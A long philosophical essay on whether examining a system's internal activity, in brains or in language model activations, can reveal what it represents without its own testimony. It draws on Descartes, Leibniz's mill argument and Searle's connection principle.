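# Whether inspecting a system's internal activity can reveal what it represents without its own testimony

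## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

Brains and artificial neural networks have internal states that seem to be about things. A rat's brain activity in a maze seems to be about where the food is, and a language model's internal activity seems to be about the city named in a question. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term that isn't specifically about intending. Scientists can measure many of these states in detail, and the question is whether such measurements can reveal what the states are about without the system telling anyone. René Descartes already gave a reason for doubt when he held that speech is the only certain sign of thought in a body. Three centuries later, John Searle held that facts about neurons do not by themselves amount to facts about meaning.

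In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a family of language models together with their training text, code and intermediate versions (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Anyone with the hardware can type in "The dog is asleep on the porch" and record every number the model computes while processing it. These numbers come without labels, so an observer still has to work out whether the model takes it to be true that a dog is asleep on a porch, or that somebody is telling a story, or only that a full stop often follows the word "porch".

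The philosopher David Lewis posed the same problem in 1974 about an imaginary man called Karl. Lewis's interpreter knows all the facts about Karl as a physical system, but not what Karl believes, wants or means, and has to "solve for the rest". David Chalmers takes this up as a research programme for AI in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he proposes "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants, drawn from its mechanisms. The physical facts about Karl include the sounds he makes, so Lewis's interpreter can use his speech as evidence, and the problem is harder without it.

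### Neurons and language models

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. A given neuron's spikes look much alike, so activity varies in which neurons fire, how often and when. Synapse strengths govern how activity in one place affects activity in another, and learning changes them.

Nobody yet has a record of a brain as complete as the one available for Olmo. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method has captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Calcium imaging covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse, but it measures fluorescence that lags behind the spikes. Voltage imaging can pick out individual spikes, but only in tens of thousands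 of neurons. Much human research relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity and cannot resolve single cells.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at one layer for one token is called an activation. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, which makes 131,072 numbers per token. The larger model has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation, which makes 327,680 per token, or about 2.3 million for the sentence about the dog if each of its seven words is one token. These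 counts exclude the intermediate results inside each layer.

The weights are a separate set of numbers, about 7 billion in the smaller model and 32 billion in the larger. Training sets them, and they determine what each layer does to its input. A model computes new activations for every input, but its weights stay the same. Chalmers compares this to how people still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing beliefs of that kind, while its activations would encode whatever judgement is active at the moment. An observer who reads only activations could therefore miss most of what a model "knows".

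### Vehicle and content

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state itself, such as a firing pattern or a direction in the space of possible activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as "there is a dog". On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the content is that the river runs north of the town.

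AI researchers often use the word "feature" both for the part of a network that represents something and for the thing it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper on image classifiers. In one passage of that paper, weights connect features to each other, so the features must be inside the network. In another, the feature is a cat's eyes and whiskers. The distinction matters because finding out what a model represents may require different experiments from finding out which part of the network represents it. Some machine-learning work now uses the philosophers' terms for this distinction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to set the scope of its claim about moving activations from one model into another. A transplanted activation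 can reliably affect the receiving model even when nobody knows what it represented.

"This unit fires for dogs" is an interpretation of a measurement. The researcher measured the unit's activity for each of many pictures, and it was high for pictures that someone had labelled "dog". The same measurements may fit "fluffy animal" or "dog-shaped thing" just as well. Testing more pictures helps, but only up to a point. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, retell a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse seen in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off. The firing record would be the same whether the system mistook a horse for a dog or the state means "dog, or horse in poor light" and the system made no mistake.

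The same problem arises in neuroscience. Textbooks call some neurons in the primary visual cortex edge detectors because they respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that this response could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small piece of texture.

Careful experiments can rule out some interpretations of what a system's internal activity represents. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers a supposed detector inside a language model that responds when somebody tampers with the model's activations. Tampering can also make an activation larger overall, so the detector might be tracking size. Researchers can test this by producing large activations without tampering, and by tampering without producing large ones, to see when the detector responds. This decides between those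 two interpretations, but it cannot rule out others that nobody has thought of yet.

Finding a concept in a system is also not enough to show what the system takes to be true. Chalmers gives the example of an observer who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model but cannot tell whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the observer found a complete proposition, they still wouldn't know whether the system believes it, wants it or is supposing it for the sake of argument. In the porch case, finding "dog", "asleep" and "porch" among the activations would be a start, but far from enough to identify a belief.

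### Different uses of "representation"

Part of the disagreement is over what "representation" means. Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort uses of the word into three levels.

On the loosest definition, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. Machine-learning researchers commonly use the word this way, and take the activations at any layer to represent the input without further argument. A stricter definition requires the information to bear on the system's goals and to be in a format the system could use. The retina's output contains enough information to identify the object in view, but no simple readout can extract it until later visual areas have untangled it. Neuroscientists who train simple decoders on brain recordings usually work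 with this definition. The strictest definition requires actual use, meaning that the state must affect what happens downstream. Philosophers often insist on this, as do some neuroscientists.

The fusiform face area, a patch of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces, illustrates why it matters what counts as representation. Suppose it also responds to an electrical outlet, which looks a little like a face. If carrying information is enough for representation, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". But if the observer assumes that the area's task is to pick out people, the same response counts as an error. Neither interpretation shows that the brain uses the signal. To find that out, researchers have to look at what happens when the area is disturbed. Electrical stimulation produces face-like percepts, and damage impairs face recognition while leaving other visual abilities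 intact.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits some research. But the loosest level is too loose for the present question, because it does not allow for a state that is wrong, and a system could be wrong about anything it takes to be true.

Surveys suggest that working scientists are less sure of the concept of representation than their papers suggest. Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, found no widely accepted view of what makes neural activity a representation, even though research on place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, routinely describes them as representing space. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, ran a larger study that 736 people completed, and analysed responses from 520 neuroscientists, psychologists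 and philosophers. A large majority in each group agreed that cognition involves representations. The study also described recordings from the face area and asked whether the activity represented the faces. Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain "responds to" or "processes" a face, but their average answer on "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree". That average did not come from two opposing camps cancelling out. When the area fired once at a house, they declined to call it a misrepresentation. Philosophers were somewhat more willing to, but the differences between disciplines were small overall, so the three levels do not correspond neatly to the three professions.

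Favela and Machery raise the possibility of reforming or dropping the concept. Richmond (2023), in a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, replied that the study's design does not suit that conclusion, which in Richmond's view rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. The reply has some force, since a scientist who hesitates over a short description of someone else's recording may simply want more data. An informal poll by Baker and colleagues at a 2024 conference suggests another source of caution. Some researchers there said they think about representation at a stricter level than they publish at, and nobody reported the reverse.

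### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that a mind cannot be inferred from its mechanism might mean that the internal states have no content, only causes and effects. Tree rings, for example, vary with a tree's age but have no content that could be false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that two language models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input, so a mapping between a model's states and the world does not prove that the model represents the world. Chalmers is more liberal about what counts as representation, and thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature.

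The same person might instead mean that the content is real but indeterminate, so that several incompatible readings fit all the facts and none is uniquely correct. Frogs are the standard example. A region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap that catches prey. Neuroscientists have known this for decades, but people still debate whether the content is closer to "frog food" or "small moving object". Perhaps nobody has run the right experiment yet, but someone could also grant that the frog represents something and deny that any fact, known or unknown, settles which reading is correct.

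A third possibility is that the content is definite but outsiders cannot access it. Anthropic encountered a practical form of this problem when it trained one copy of its model Claude to describe another copy's activations in words. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can check these descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation actually encodes. This worry makes sense only if the activation has some content that a description could get right.

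Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A decoder that reliably identifies which picture a person is looking at shows that outsiders can learn something, but it may work whether the underlying state means "face" or "face-like thing". Failing to find the content by looking inside also doesn't show that the content is indeterminate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* lists information, function, structural correspondence and downstream use among the things that philosophers think might fix content. Externalists hold that content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history. If they are right, an observer who examines only the system's internals could lack the facts that fix its content. Olmo 3 is therefore an unusually good test case, since its training history is also open to inspection.

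### What testimony is for

Testimony here means only what a system says about its own states. If a model is asked for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" is ordinary output, but a further statement that it was confident of the answer is testimony. When a monkey has learned to signal which way a field of dots is drifting, its signal is also ordinary output because it is about the dots.

Testimony can supply the labels a researcher uses to build a decoder. Researchers usually build one by pairing many recordings with descriptions of what was happening during each. Often the experimenter can provide the description, having chosen to show a face rather than a house. For a dream or a private train of thought, only the subject may be able to provide it. A decoder built from such reports might later work on someone who stays silent, but building it still required testimony.

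Researchers can also use testimony to check a reading they have already made. For example, when they stimulate the face area, they know the resulting percepts are face-like because patients describe them. Where researchers have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer, they can use that as the check instead. Testimony is also a weaker check than it looks if the speaker is guessing. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether the reports were accurate. A model can accurately report a state by inferring it from what it has learned about systems like itself, without any special access to that state.

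The last role differs from the others because testimony would be part of what makes a state meaningful. Someone might hold that a state means something only because its owner could say what it means, or at least has a language to say it in. An animal without language would then have no contents for an observer to find. Better instruments alone could not refute this view. Researchers might build a decoder without using the subject's words and confirm its readings against ground truth, and a defender of the view could still reply that they had found information but not content. Answering that reply takes an argument about what content is, as well as a better decoder.

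## Descartes and Leibniz on looking inside a body

René Descartes (1596–1650) held that an anatomist could explain everything an animal does and still not know whether it thinks. He set this out in a letter to the English philosopher Henry More on 5 February 1649, which appears in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013). People believe that animals think, he wrote, because animals' organs and movements resemble their own, and because they suppose that a single soul both moves their bodies and thinks. Descartes instead found two causes of movement in people. One is mechanical and depends on the structure of the organs and on "animal spirits", a fine matter that he thought ran through the nerves. The other is the mind. In convulsions, the mechanical cause alone moves the body, against the person's will. Descartes thought the mechanical cause could explain everything animals do, including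 the cunning of dogs and foxes, so nothing in their behaviour proves that they think.

Descartes says nobody can prove that animals don't think either, because the human mind "doesn't reach into their hearts", so he turns to what is probable. Animals have eyes and ears like ours, so they may well have sensations like ours, and human sensation includes thought. But people can build automata that move without thinking, and nature could presumably produce better ones. He also thinks worms and flies are more likely to be machines than to have immortal souls. His main reason for doubting that animals think is that nobody has ever seen one use real speech, meaning sounds or gestures that relate to a thought and not to a natural impulse such as hunger or fear. He calls speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

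### What counts as speech

Descartes explained what he meant by speech in a 1646 letter to the English nobleman William Cavendish. Speech uses signs, which can be spoken words or gestures, since deaf people who cannot speak use gestures as others use words. The signs must refer to something that comes up, which rules out parrots but not mad people, whose talk is about something even when it makes little sense. They must also not express a passion. If a magpie always gets a titbit for saying "hullo" to its mistress, the word only expresses its wish to eat.

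In Part Five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes says that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. He thinks two tests would distinguish a machine in human shape from a person. The first is language. The machine might produce words, and might even ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out in pain when you touch it in another. But it could not arrange words in varied ways to answer the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is the range of tasks it can do. The machine would fail at some tasks however well it did others, and doing one task well would not show that it had a mind, just as nobody concludes that a clock has a mind because it keeps time better than a person can. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument" that serves in any situation, while a machine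 needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for practical purposes, to fit enough arrangements into one machine for it to handle everything that happens in life.

Both tests rely on outward behaviour. Part Five also describes the heart at length, including its valves and vessels, so Descartes was willing to study the inside of a body. Yet he never suggests opening the suspect machine to see whether it thinks.

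### Signs that do not resemble what they signify

Descartes's letter to More concerns whether a body contains any thought. His work on the senses gives a reason to doubt that an anatomist could tell which thought goes with which state of the brain. He begins the treatise on light in *The World and Other Writings* by observing that words make people think of things the words don't resemble. A listener can understand a remark perfectly and afterwards be unable to say what language it was in. If words can do this by human convention, Descartes asks, why couldn't nature have set up a sign that gives us the sensation of light without resembling it?

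Descartes offers two examples from touch. A feather drawn across a sleepy child's lips causes a tickle, but nothing in the feather resembles a tickle. A soldier comes back from battle in pain and believes he is wounded, until a surgeon takes off his armour and finds a strap caught underneath. If touch had put an image of the strap into the soldier's mind, he says, the soldier wouldn't have needed a surgeon to tell him what he was feeling. Looking at the soldier's body corrected his mistake about the cause of his pain, but the surgeon knew to look for a cause only because the soldier said he was hurting.

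Descartes gives some encouragement to an anatomist who hopes to find pictures in the brain. In the *Optics*, he describes the picture that forms at the back of a dead animal's eye and says that such images pass on into the brain. However, he denies that sensations have to resemble the movements that cause them. A picture of a dog in somebody's brain would not show that person a dog the way it shows the anatomist one, because the person has no second pair of eyes to look at it with.

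Ortín Nadal (2024), in *Descartes on Natural Signs and the Case of Sensory Perception*, argues that Descartes meant the comparison with language seriously. On this interpretation, a motion in the brain is a natural sign, and the mind responds to it by forming an idea. In the *Meditations*, Descartes says God could have made the brain motion that now makes us feel a pain in the foot indicate something else, such as the motion itself. As Ortín Nadal notes, it follows that nobody can work out what a sign will produce in the mind just by inspecting the sign.

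This passage and the letter to More together make a stronger case against inspection than either text makes alone. Mechanism doesn't show whether an animal thinks, and if the animal does think, the motions in its brain need not look like what it is thinking about. But Descartes also held that nature fixes the link between motion and idea, so the same motion regularly brings the same idea. This leaves a gap in the case, because people can learn a regular link. An anatomist could list brain motions with their matching ideas and look up a motion the next time it occurred. As with any decoder, the anatomist would need a source for the labels, and a dog, unlike a person, can't supply them by saying what it is feeling.

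The anatomist could try to fill the second column by noting what was in front of the dog at the time. Descartes could answer that the column would then list flames and bones instead of ideas. That is a fair point about what the method establishes, but speech is less special than it first appears, because spoken words don't resemble thoughts either and a listener has to learn what they mean. Descartes himself says that deaf people invent signs and that those who live with them learn the language, given the time. They learn it by watching which signs go with which situations. An observer of brains might hope to learn what brain activity represents in the same way.

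Descartes would probably have resisted this extension of his view. According to Ortín Nadal, he speaks of signs only where a human mind is there to respond to them, and he chiefly wanted to explain how brain motions bring about sensations, not what we would now call content. For him, a motion in a dog's brain may therefore have no hidden meaning. The translator of *The World* also points out that the comparison with language leaves it unclear what the motion signifies. A speaker has a thought to convey, but when someone sees a flame, it's hard to say whether the motion in their brain stands for the flame or for the sensation of light.

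### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz makes a different argument about looking inside in section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), a short summary of his philosophy. He imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but would never find anything to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

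So far the visitor has only failed to find an explanation of perception, and Leibniz needs a further step to conclude that the machine doesn't perceive. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, finds this step in a principle Leibniz had stated as early as 1669, that a body can have only properties whose causes lie in its essence. Leibniz's opponents thought matter had only size, shape and motion. If perception can't follow from those, no machine made of such matter can naturally have it.

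Descartes had made an exception to his doubts for bodies that speak, but Leibniz makes none. In a 1702 letter to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, discussed by Duncan in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, Leibniz grants that a machine could produce "the most wonderful things in the world", but not that it could perceive them. Conversation would presumably be one of those things, but a visitor who entered a talking mill would still find only parts pushing one another. Leibniz's argument also covers much more than Descartes's "thought", because he defines perception as a passing state that represents many things in a unity and doesn't require the perceiver to be aware of it.

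In the same letter, Leibniz makes a remark that matters more for reading content. He says that nothing visible comes closer to thought than an image in a mirror, and that traces in the brain could be no more accurate than such an image. Duncan explains that Leibniz used "expression" for an orderly correspondence between two things, like that between a map and a city. A brain or a mill can express its surroundings in this sense, so a patient visitor might find a map of the outside world in the positions of the mill's wheels. Leibniz would say the map wasn't a perception, but only because he thought perception was expression in something simple, and a mill has parts. That reason depends on his theory of simple substances, which Duncan points out a materialist was unlikely to accept.

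The mill argument is also about explaining perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* describes the visitor's problem as finding nothing to reveal that the machine's workings are those of a conscious being. A visitor with that problem could still learn what the machine perceives. They might notice that one wheel turns whenever a flame is in front of the machine, and use the wheel to predict what the machine will do next, without knowing why a turning wheel should amount to a perception.

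### Is the visitor looking at the wrong scale?

Leibniz several times considered the objection that the visitor finds nothing because a mill is too crude, and that perception depends on much finer parts. In texts that Lodge collects, he replies that crude and subtle machines differ only in degree, and that it makes no difference whether the parts are solid or fluid. If our senses were sharp enough to see the small parts of a subtle machine, it would look to us as a crude one does now. This is a reasonable answer if small parts work by the same rules as large ones, as most of his contemporaries believed.

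Leibniz's thought experiment of a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill doesn't address the worry that a visitor inside would be too close to see what the whole machine is doing. Someone standing inside a giant adding machine would see gears turning and could easily leave without learning that it adds. Leibniz enlarged his machine in proportion, which preserves its organisation. A visitor who recorded the position of every wheel in the adding machine over many runs might notice that one wheel always ends up at the sum of two others, but they would first have to guess which positions stand for which numbers, or ask someone who uses the machine. So a visitor's failure to find anything in the mill is poor evidence that nothing is there, but even seeing the whole machine at the right scale may not be enough to tell what it represents.

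Pruss (2010), in *could something made of gears be person*, restates Leibniz's mill argument so that it no longer depends on what a visitor sees. His target is functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made from. Pruss argues that if materialism is true, then functionalism is true, and any physical system that can do sufficiently complex computations can be a mind. Large gears can do arbitrarily complex computations if something keeps them turning, so a mind could consist of gears, which Pruss's Leibniz takes to be absurd. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the machine's size. But a functionalist can accept that a mind could be made of gears, and the argument then depends on how absurd that seems.

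Leibniz's own version has a similar weakness. A materialist thinks that perception consists of parts pushing one another, so pointing out that the visitor sees only such parts doesn't refute materialism. Leibniz himself wrote in a 1702 reply to Bayle, as Lodge reports, that saying one can't conceive of something proves nothing unless one shows where it conflicts with reason. He didn't always keep to this. Duncan shows that just before the mill passage in the *New Essays*, his reply to John Locke, Leibniz argues in the same way against Newton's theory of gravity. He claims that matter can't naturally attract other matter at a distance because no one could conceive of a mechanical explanation for it. He was wrong about gravity. Duncan doesn't think this proves him wrong about minds, since it isn't clear that physics beyond clockwork makes perception any easier to explain. But the mistake does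 show how unreliable people can be when they judge that something will never have an explanation.

### Animals, infants and machines that talk

Descartes's test is more reliable for recognising thought than for ruling it out. In the *Discourse* he said that animals' failure to speak shows they have no reason at all, though he later admitted to More that nobody can prove they lack thought. He connects speech to thought by claiming that animals would tell us their thoughts if they had any, since they readily tell us when they are angry or hungry. This assumes that any creature with a thought could also express it in signs. A rat might know where the food is without being able to say so, and experimenters can look for that knowledge in its brain.

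"Thought" in these letters is also narrower than content. Descartes doesn't deny that animals have sensation, so far as it depends on bodily organs, and he describes the magpie as wishing to eat. A wish to eat is about food, and a bird that says "hullo" because it expects a titbit is mistaken if none comes. Such an expectation is close to a state that can be right or wrong about something. Descartes would say that all this can happen mechanically, without thought. Even if he is right, a silent animal could have internal states with content that an observer could find.

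More objected that the argument from silence would also deny minds to infants. Descartes replied in April 1649 that he credited infants with minds only because they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals show no certain sign of thought at any age. The reply is sensible, but it means that an individual need not speak if others of its kind do. Descartes had gone further two years earlier, in a letter to the French diplomat Pierre Chanut. He suggested that the soul probably feels joy when it first joins the body, because the body must then be in good condition, and next feels love for the matter that nourishes it. He thought this nourishment warms the heart before birth, which is why people in love still feel heat there. This was a guess, and not a very good one, but Descartes was trying to infer what someone who cannot yet speak is feeling from the state of their body and what they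 need.

Machines that talk are a more serious problem for Descartes. He could not imagine a machine that responded to the meaning of whatever people said to it, and language models now do this on almost any subject. His flexibility test holds up slightly better, since a model that writes well may do other things badly. But the test assumes that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and a language model uses the same weights to translate a letter and to write a computer program. It is also hard to dismiss the model as an elaborate magpie. Developers do use rewards in training, but the magpie has one word tied to one want, and a model can answer a question that nobody has asked before.

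Someone who trusts the test could conclude that the machine thinks, but Descartes could not, because he held that the soul cannot come from matter. He argued that mechanism could produce everything dogs and foxes do, so nothing they do proves that they think. Mechanism also produces a language model's sentences, and anyone can record the steps in an open model such as Olmo, so by the same standard the sentences don't prove that the model thinks. If human brains also produce speech mechanically, other people's conversation doesn't prove that they think either. Descartes avoided that conclusion by supposing that no mechanism could hold a conversation, an engineering prediction that turned out to be wrong.

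Fluent machines also make it harder to compile the dictionary of brain motions and ideas. Whoever records the ideas has to be able to trust what the speaker says, and a machine may write "I see a flame" because those words are likely to come next, whether or not it represents a flame. John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese gives good answers in it by following rules, relies on the same possibility. An observer can still compare the machine's words with its activations, but needs another reason to think the words describe what the activations represent.

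## Searle's argument that neural facts are not facts about meaning

The American philosopher John Searle argued that even a complete description of someone's neurons would not be a description of what that person thinks or wants. He published a six-step version of the argument in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) and a seven-step version in chapter 7 of his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle rejected Descartes's soul and Leibniz's simple substances. He held that brain processes cause everything mental, and that mental states are features of the brain and as much a part of biology as digestion. He therefore had to distinguish facts about neurons from facts about meaning without assuming that the head contains anything besides a brain.

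The gap concerns what Searle calls aspectual shape, the way a mental state presents its object. Someone who has never heard of chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, although water is H2O. Likewise, someone who recognises the Morning Star at dawn may not believe they are looking at the Evening Star, although both are Venus. Searle thinks every belief, desire and perception presents its object under some aspects and not others, and that these aspects are part of what makes it the state it is.

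### The seven steps

1. Some things really have intentionality, and others only behave as if they did. Water running downhill looks as if it is trying to find the easiest route, but it isn't literally trying. Searle says that if the as-if cases counted, everything would be mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have the real kind. Searle, writing in 1992, says that a man who is asleep literally believes that George Bush is president.
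3. Every state with real intentionality has an aspectual shape, and this must matter to the person who has the state.
4. Nobody can fully capture an aspectual shape by describing behaviour or neurons.
5. While a state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neurophysiology. A man in dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but the only things going on in his brain are events among neurons.
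6. This looks like a contradiction, because the sleeper's belief has an aspectual shape and nothing is there to give it one. Searle's way out is that an unconscious belief is a possible conscious thought, and has its aspectual shape only in that sense.
7. What exists in the sleeper's head is therefore a feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts. Searle compares this to calling a substance bleach or poison, which describes a chemical by what it can do.

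Most of the dispute is about whether neurons really cannot capture an aspectual shape, and whether consciousness is the only thing left that could.

### The brain-o-scope

Searle starts with behaviour. Walking to a tap for water is also walking to a tap for H2O, so watching someone do it doesn't settle which they want. He thinks the same is true of neurons, though less obviously. He imagines a perfect science of the brain and a "brain-o-scope" that a scientist puts on someone's skull to see that the person wants water but not H2O. Searle says the scientist would still be making an inference, and would need a lawlike connection between the pattern of neural firing and the desire.

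Searle holds that neural facts are always causally sufficient for mental facts. He therefore allows that someone with perfect causal knowledge might be able to infer a person's desires from their neurons, at least in the few cases where a law connects the two. Later in the chapter, he supposes that people want water if and only if their brains are in a certain configuration. With a science like that, he says, we could certainly identify mental states by their causes in the brain, much as we can define colours by wavelength.

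Searle's claim is mainly about what content consists in. A sailor can predict a storm from a low barometer reading, but the reading isn't the storm. Similarly, a pattern of neural firing might reliably show that someone wants water, but Searle would still deny that the firing, described only as firing, makes the desire one for water rather than for H2O.

Searle has no objection in principle to the dictionary of brain motions and ideas that the anatomist hoped to compile, but he doesn't explain where its labels would come from. A scientist could wear the brain-o-scope themselves when thirsty, then assume that other people's brains work the same way. That assumption is reasonable, but extending it to rats is shakier, and extending it to a language model, which has no neurons to compare, is very hard to justify.

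Schröder (1995), in a commentary on the 1990 article, thinks the argument confuses claims about what exists with claims about what we can know. Searle's wording makes this objection understandable. He says that behavioural evidence always leaves aspectual shape underdetermined, which sounds like a point about evidence, but he insists that he isn't making an epistemic point. He also supports the step about neurons mostly with a remark about descriptions, that specifying the firings in neural terms does not yet specify the desire.

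The philosopher Paul Churchland criticized this kind of argument in a 1994 review of the book for the London Review of Books. He was mainly addressing Searle's claim that consciousness can't be reduced to anything physical, but his objection applies here too. Suppose John knows that aspirin relieves pain but doesn't know that acetylsalicylic acid does. It would be a mistake to conclude that aspirin isn't acetylsalicylic acid, because the difference lies only in what John knows. Likewise, a neural description might never mention water and still describe a desire for water. Searle's own example supports this objection, since water and H2O are the same substance under two descriptions.

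Searle anticipated some of this. He says his claim is about which features exist, and that a description of neurons leaves out the first-person character of a pain. Churchland replies that this assumes what Searle set out to prove. He adds that when small-scale events cause a large-scale property, the property usually consists in something on the small scale. Removing energy from water molecules makes the water solid, and its solidity consists in the molecules being held in place by bonds. If mental states are like that, then neural facts do make up mental facts.

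William Dowling, a reader, defended Searle in a letter to the magazine, arguing that physics can explain what the heat of a stove is, but John's sensation of heat remains to be explained. This defends Searle better on sensation than on content, because wanting water under the aspect "water" doesn't obviously involve any special sensation. However, Churchland hasn't shown that neurons fix aspectual shape. Churchland's case rests on the hope that neuroscience will explain why a particular pattern of firing is about water as water.

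### Asking the person

Searle argues that a person's answers to questions don't fix the aspectual shape of their desire either. A person might say yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?", but he thinks nothing in their behaviour determines what they mean by the two words. They might think "H2O" is a brand of mineral water, and further questions would only produce more words that need interpreting. Descartes took speech as the one certain sign of thought, whereas Searle treats it as more behaviour, like walking to the tap. Speech may be good evidence of what someone wants, but it isn't what makes the desire a desire for water.

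The book gives an example of mistaken testimony. A hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he comes out of the trance. The man does so, and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle accepts that the man is unconsciously following the order and that the watch isn't the real reason. Onlookers know this without looking inside the man's brain, because they heard the hypnotist.

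In another of Searle's examples, doctors treat a patient who is going blind by gradually replacing the failing brain with silicon chips. In one version, the patient's behaviour stays normal while their conscious experience shrinks. The patient hears their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me", but can't see anything and has no control over the voice. An observer who trusted the report would wrongly believe that the patient could see.

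In his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), the philosopher Daniel Dennett found a gap in this story. The chips may have produced a second consciousness, which sees the red object and truthfully says so. Dennett argues that neither the doctors nor the fading patient could ever find out. This is awkward for Searle, who relies on consciousness to fix meaning because neurons and words can't. On Searle's account, when someone consciously thinks about their thirst, the aspectual shape is the way they are thinking of what they want. Nobody could then tell whether a talking body's words and internal states have definite meanings without knowing whether it is conscious.

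Searle relies on consciousness, but he rejects the theory that people know their own conscious states with certainty, and also the theory that they know them by a kind of inner perception. A thirsty child may describe poorly what it wants, or be too young to describe it at all, and still want water. A lack of testimony therefore matters less to Searle than it did to Descartes.

### The connection principle

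Searle concludes that every unconscious state with real intentionality is in principle accessible to consciousness, which he calls the connection principle. His belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is mental even when he isn't thinking about it, because he could bring it to mind. The myelin that insulates his nerve fibres may be essential to his thinking, but there is nothing mental about it for him to become conscious of. Searle applies the same test to the unconscious rules that the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks people use to form sentences, and to the stages of visual processing described by the neuroscientist David Marr. Nobody can become aware of these rules or stages, so he classes them with the myelin as neural mechanisms, which we can only describe as if they represented something.

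Searle raises an objection to his own argument. Suppose some people have exactly the brain configuration that goes with wanting water, and go looking for water, but their brains are built so that they can never be aware of the desire. They seem to have an unconscious desire that can't become conscious. Searle replies that the configuration is still capable of causing a conscious desire, but something in these people blocks it.

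The philosopher Ned Block turned this reply against him. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". If they are told that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will pronounce "blinger" like "singer", so they haven't just memorised a list. They may be following a rule without being aware of it. Block imagines people whose brains apply the same rule in the same way, but who are aware of doing so. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers have the same configuration plus something that blocks awareness of the rule, so their rule is mental after all. Someone could tell a similar story about almost any unconscious process, so the connection principle would exclude almost nothing. Searle needs to say more about what "in principle" means.

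Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raise the same question in *What Is The Connection Principle?* If the principle means only that we can conceive of an unconscious state becoming conscious, Chomsky can accept it. They imagine a pill that lets people become conscious of the rules of grammar. Anyone who took it could find the rules by introspection, but that wouldn't refute linguistics. Fodor and Lepore argue that to challenge Chomsky, Searle has to claim that the very same unconscious state could have been conscious.

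Fodor and Lepore doubt that every unconscious state with content could become conscious. What kind of state something is depends partly on what it can do, and becoming conscious changes that. In their example, people with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it, but they guess its first letter and number of syllables much better than chance. On one standard explanation, the word's mental entry is active but below the threshold for consciousness. Once it crosses the threshold it behaves very differently, so having the word on the tip of your tongue and remembering it may be two different states. The first would then have content but could never have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore compare a shout and a whisper, which can have the same content even though a particular shout could not have been a whisper.

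They admit that this is a technical objection. Searle may also have an answer to it, because his last step requires only that an unconscious state can cause the right conscious thought, not that it could have been that thought. Their other complaint is more serious. Searle arrives at consciousness by elimination, and they ask why the missing ingredient shouldn't be relative humidity or the time of day. The comparison is a little unfair, since consciously thinking of something as water at least has something to do with aspects, but they are right that Searle doesn't explain how consciousness gives a state its aspectual shape.

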